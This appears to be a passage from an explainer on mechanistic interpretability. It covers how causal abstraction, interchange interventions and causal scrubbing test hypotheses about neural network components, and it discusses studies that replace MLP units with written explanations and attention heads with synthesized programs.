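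Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, list three conditions that mainstream philosophical theories require for a pattern of activation to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting. An answer of 12 is evidence that the pattern meets the last two conditions, since the network behaves as though the first two numbers added up to 9 when they add up to 3.

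The theory behind these tests is called causal abstraction. Write the description as a small program with a variable S = x₁ + x₂ and an output S + x₃, and match S with the component. The program is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every pair of inputs *b* and *s*,

network's answer on *b* with the component's output from *s* = program's answer on *b* with the value of S from *s*

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) propose this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as a search for intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network. In practice, the network and the algorithm rarely agree for every pair of inputs, so a researcher can report how often they do.

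A failed test doesn't refute the program, because the researcher may have matched S with the wrong component. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of the method, since someone has to decide which matches to test.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses ABA patterns, in which the third item repeats the first, and ABB patterns, in which it repeats the second. The researchers swapped the outputs of attention heads between contexts with different patterns. For three heads in the first layer, this changed the model's output in the expected way. The swap alone doesn't show whether the heads encode the abstract pattern or particular tokens, so the researchers also compared the heads' representations across inputs.

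### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes one component and leaves the others intact, so it doesn't test the claim that nothing else matters. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole hypothesis at once. The experimenter replaces every activation with one from another input wherever the hypothesis implies this should make no difference.

Take the hypothesis that component A holds the sum of the first two numbers, component B holds the third, the output adds A and B, and nothing else matters. The procedure is:

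1. Choose a reference input at random, such as 1 + 2 + 3. The right answer is 6.
2. For A, choose a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as 0 + 3 + 8, and use A's output on that input.
3. For B, choose a random input with the same third number, such as 7 + 9 + 3.
4. For everything else that feeds the output, use a random input, such as 5 + 5 + 1.
5. If the hypothesis also covers how A or B gets its value, apply the same procedure to the parts it reads from, and so on back to the input.
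6. Compute the network's answer from this mixture and record the loss.
7. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the losses.

The score is

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss)

where the shuffled loss is the intact network's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned to inputs. If the hypothesis about the sum is right, the network answers (0 + 3) + 3 = 6, and the score is 100 per cent.

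Now suppose the hypothesis is that A holds only the first number, when it really holds the sum. Step 2 then keeps the first number and changes the second at random. If the numbers are random digits from 0 to 9 and the loss is the squared error, the scrubbed loss averages 16.5 and the shuffled loss 49.5. The score is 1 − 16.5/49.5, or 67 per cent, although the network now gives the right answer only one time in ten. This score is fair in that the hypothesis accounts for two of the three numbers, but it does not mean that the network still works most of the time.

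### Brackets and repeated text

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. The researchers made three claims about it:

- Two heads report whether the string starts with an open bracket and has as many open as closed brackets. A third head reports whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative.
- The first two heads depend on the opening bracket and on a first-layer head that computes the share of brackets that are open.
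- The third head depends, at each position, on whether the depth is negative there.

Testing the first two claims together recovered 88 per cent of performance, the first and third recovered 84 per cent, and all three recovered 72 per cent. A more detailed hypothesis permits more replacements, so it has more ways to fail. The test of the full hypothesis combined activations from up to 51 different inputs for a single answer.

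The claim about the first-layer head includes a formula for its output. At the start of the string, this head attends roughly evenly to all the brackets. Each open bracket contributes about the same vector *h*, and each closed bracket contributes about −*h*. If a share *p* of the brackets is open, the head's output is therefore about

*p h* − (1 − *p*) *h* = (2*p* − 1) *h*

which is zero when the numbers are equal. The researchers treated this term as the part that matters and took the rest of the output from an unrelated input. The score hardly changed, which is good evidence that the formula covers what the later heads use.

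They then tested induction heads, which continue repeated text, in a language model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. In the textbook account, a first-layer head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then finds a position whose preceding token matches the current one and copies the token there. On web text where this strategy often helps, the textbook account recovered only 35 per cent of performance. The score rose to 86 per cent after the researchers allowed the head to match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more first-layer information reach it, and handled three first-layer heads as special cases. The longer match fits the later finding that one of GPT-2's induction heads mostly needs at least two tokens to match. However, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* acknowledges that the hypotheses are neither fully specific nor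 fully understandable to people.

The bracket scores also look better than they are. A score of 72 per cent corresponds to a loss of 1.22, but a model that gave every string a 26 per cent chance of being balanced would have a loss of about 0.57, because 26 per cent of the test strings are balanced. The score is high because the scale starts from the shuffled loss of 4.30, where the model is confidently wrong. The researchers expected that recalibrating the scrubbed model's confident answers would make it much better than a constant guess, but the percentage alone doesn't show this.

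Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, wrote in later comments on Redwood Research's post that he was unsure what the percentages meant, and that the main contribution was negative results about existing explanations. He has since come to doubt that anyone will produce very faithful explanations of anything but toy models. He suggests judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. Another commenter replied that the method has worked fairly well on very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic.

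### Written explanations in place of an MLP block

At the research group EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried to replace part of a language model with explanations in English. They chose the MLP block in the sixth layer of Pythia 160M, a small model, and proceeded as follows:

1. Train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the block. It has 32,768 units, of which only 32 are active at a time.
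2. Have a language model write a one-sentence explanation of what activates each unit.
3. Give each explanation and a piece of text to a second language model, the simulator, which rates from 0 to 10 how active the unit should be on the last token.
4. Adjust the ratings so that each unit's predicted activations have the same distribution as its real ones, and keep the 32 largest.
5. Use these predictions in place of the real activations. The transcoder's own output vectors stay the same, so the test covers what activates a unit and not what the unit does to later layers.

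Paulo and Belrose compared the resulting loss with that of earlier versions of Pythia, which had seen less training data:

| What replaces the MLP block | Share of the training data that gives a similar loss |
|---|---|
| Transcoder with its real activations | 25% |
| Transcoder with every activation simulated | 10–15% |
| Zero | Similar to full simulation |
| Transcoder with simulated activations, no adjustment | Almost none |

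So the explanations did about as well as having no block. When Paulo and Belrose simulated only a random subset of units, the model did worse than with zeros. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

They attribute the failure mainly to false alarms. The simulator correctly recognised an inactive unit about 80 per cent of the time. With more than 32,700 inactive units, it would wrongly activate about 6,500 of them, compared with 32 that should be active. Even if it recognised 99 per cent of inactive units, there would be over 300 false alarms. The adjustment in step 4 removes most of them, but it also sets some units to zero that should be active. An explanation such as "active on words about the sea" therefore has to be precise about where the unit is *inactive*, which is easy to forget when reading a list of its strongest examples.

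The result is strong evidence against using short automatic explanations in this way, but the simulator may have caused some of the poor performance. The adjustment also matters, because with the empirical distribution of activations as the target, the rewritten model did better than with zeros. Paulo and Belrose expect a larger calibration sample to help too, but simulating every unit on 10,000 prompts already takes about 327 million predictions.

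### Programs in place of attention patterns

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced attention patterns with computer programs. They recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the weights to a language model, which wrote a Python function that predicts them from the text alone. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in GPT-2 small, BERT, TinyLlama and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They then matched each head with the best program in the collection, which was usually written for a different head.

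The score for a match is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights at each position, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and 0.1 to the previous one, while a program gives everything to the first token. The score is 0.9/(1 + 0.1), or 82 per cent. But the 0.1 that the program misses may be the part that matters, because many heads attend to the first token when they have nothing to contribute. The average score was 79 per cent for the Llama model. For GPT-2, the paper gives 69 per cent in the main text and 61 per cent in an appendix.

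When Hayes and colleagues inserted the programs, they started with the best matches. With a quarter of the heads replaced, the average increase in perplexity was as low as 16 per cent. They ran two controls in the same order:

- Programs from the wrong category, such as one that follows grammar in place of one that attends to the first token, raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent within the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads.
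- Zeroing the heads did more damage than the programs at every level in GPT-2 and Llama. In TinyLlama there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads were gone.

The zero control is more informative than the wrong-program control. A wrong program makes a head fetch misleading information, much as spoofing does in ablation experiments, so it is easy to beat. Beating zero on GPT-2 and Llama shows that the programs preserve something useful, at least on text like the stories the language model used to write them.

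On six multiple-choice tests, Hayes and colleagues could replace 30 to 40 per cent of the heads with programs without a significant loss of accuracy. Their conclusion that the method can almost completely capture the role of that many heads goes too far, because the tests can't show what a head does if the model does about as well without it. On the same tests, deleting the heads did about as well as inserting programs until roughly half of GPT-2's heads and a third of TinyLlama's were gone.

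The programs also replace only the attention weights. The head's own matrices still determine what it takes from each position and what it writes to the residual stream. A successful replacement is therefore evidence that a head attends to the previous token, for example, but not that it copies that token. The earlier test of head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which kept only the part of the head's output that copy suppression predicts, comes closer to testing the whole role.

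### Several descriptions can pass

In the addition example, a component that stores only the sum passes the same tests as one that stores both numbers. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish them either, because the answer is right in both cases. A finer intervention might, if the component stores the two numbers in separate directions. A researcher could then replace the first number without changing the second, which is impossible if the component stores only the sum.

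*Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* tests the method on artificial computations whose workings are known. One adds four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. The right order gave a loss of zero, and the loss grew as the claimed order got further from the true one. But when a computation compared 1/x with 1/y, the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y also got a perfect score. The two calculations use different steps but always agree for positive numbers.

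A Redwood researcher replied that scrubbing can distinguish, for example, two methods of sorting a list if the hypothesis breaks the method into steps and matches each step with part of the network. This is right, but each step may again have several possible implementations. *ScrubID identifiability aware auditing for mechanistic interpretability* cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed the possible explanations of Boolean functions and small networks and found that uniqueness can fail at several stages. ScrubID itself highlights the circuit with the shortest description among those that pass. That is a sensible rule for choosing what to test next, but the network may not use the shortest method.

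If two descriptions of a component agree on every input and intervention that anyone cares about, choosing between them may be unnecessary. More often they agree only on the inputs tested. In the bracket study, the first claim was that two heads only compare the numbers of open and closed brackets, which recovered 88 per cent of performance. Adding a check on the first bracket raised this to 93 per cent. No one could have told from the 88 per cent alone that this check was missing.

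### Averages, repairs and untested inputs

An average loss can also hide changes that cancel out. The invented unit U, for example, helped on half of the inputs and did equal harm on the rest. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* finds that this kind of cancellation can let false hypotheses pass, mainly when the network being explained is often wrong.

In the discussion of that post, one commenter proposed comparing the losses input by input, and another proposed comparing the network's full output before and after. A Redwood researcher objected that a network's outputs contain random interference, which an explanation of its average performance needn't reproduce. Both sides seem right about different claims. An explanation of why a model does well on average can leave out the interference, but an average isn't enough to support a claim about what a component does on each input. A third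 proposal is to look for the permitted swap that does the most harm. This would prevent the known cases of cancellation but give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

Making a hypothesis more specific doesn't always make the test harder. In one bracket experiment, a more specific hypothesis raised the score from 77 to 84 per cent. It allowed the researchers to draw parts of the same activation from different inputs, which diluted false signs of imbalance that had been causing errors. They judged the gain illegitimate. Redwood Research proposes letting an adversary add whatever detail changes the result most, so that a hypothesis can't benefit from leaving detail out.

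Self-repair affects substitutions as well as ablations. If a backup component also holds the sum of the first two numbers, a poor substitute may pass because the backup supplies the right value. The backup can also make a correct description fail an interchange test, because the network receives 9 from one component and 3 from the other. Causal scrubbing avoids the first problem by giving random inputs to every component that the hypothesis omits. An omitted backup can then only lower the score, as it should when the hypothesis is incomplete.

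Passing a test also supports the claim only for the inputs tried. Suppose the component in the addition network holds only the last digit of the first two numbers' sum, and another component records whether to carry a one. Every test in which those two numbers add up to less than 10 would still support the claim that the component holds their whole sum. But if the researcher inserts its output from 7 + 8 + 1 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3, the claim predicts 15 + 3 = 18, and the network answers 5 + 3 = 8.

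More random tests of the same kind would never find this error. The researcher has to think of a rival description and choose an input on which the two disagree. Scrubbing can only use swaps for which the dataset contains suitable inputs, so it can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines understanding partly as the ability to predict a network's behaviour on arbitrary inputs. By that standard, researchers would do better to publish a substitute together with the inputs on which its output should differ from a rival's, so that others can try them.
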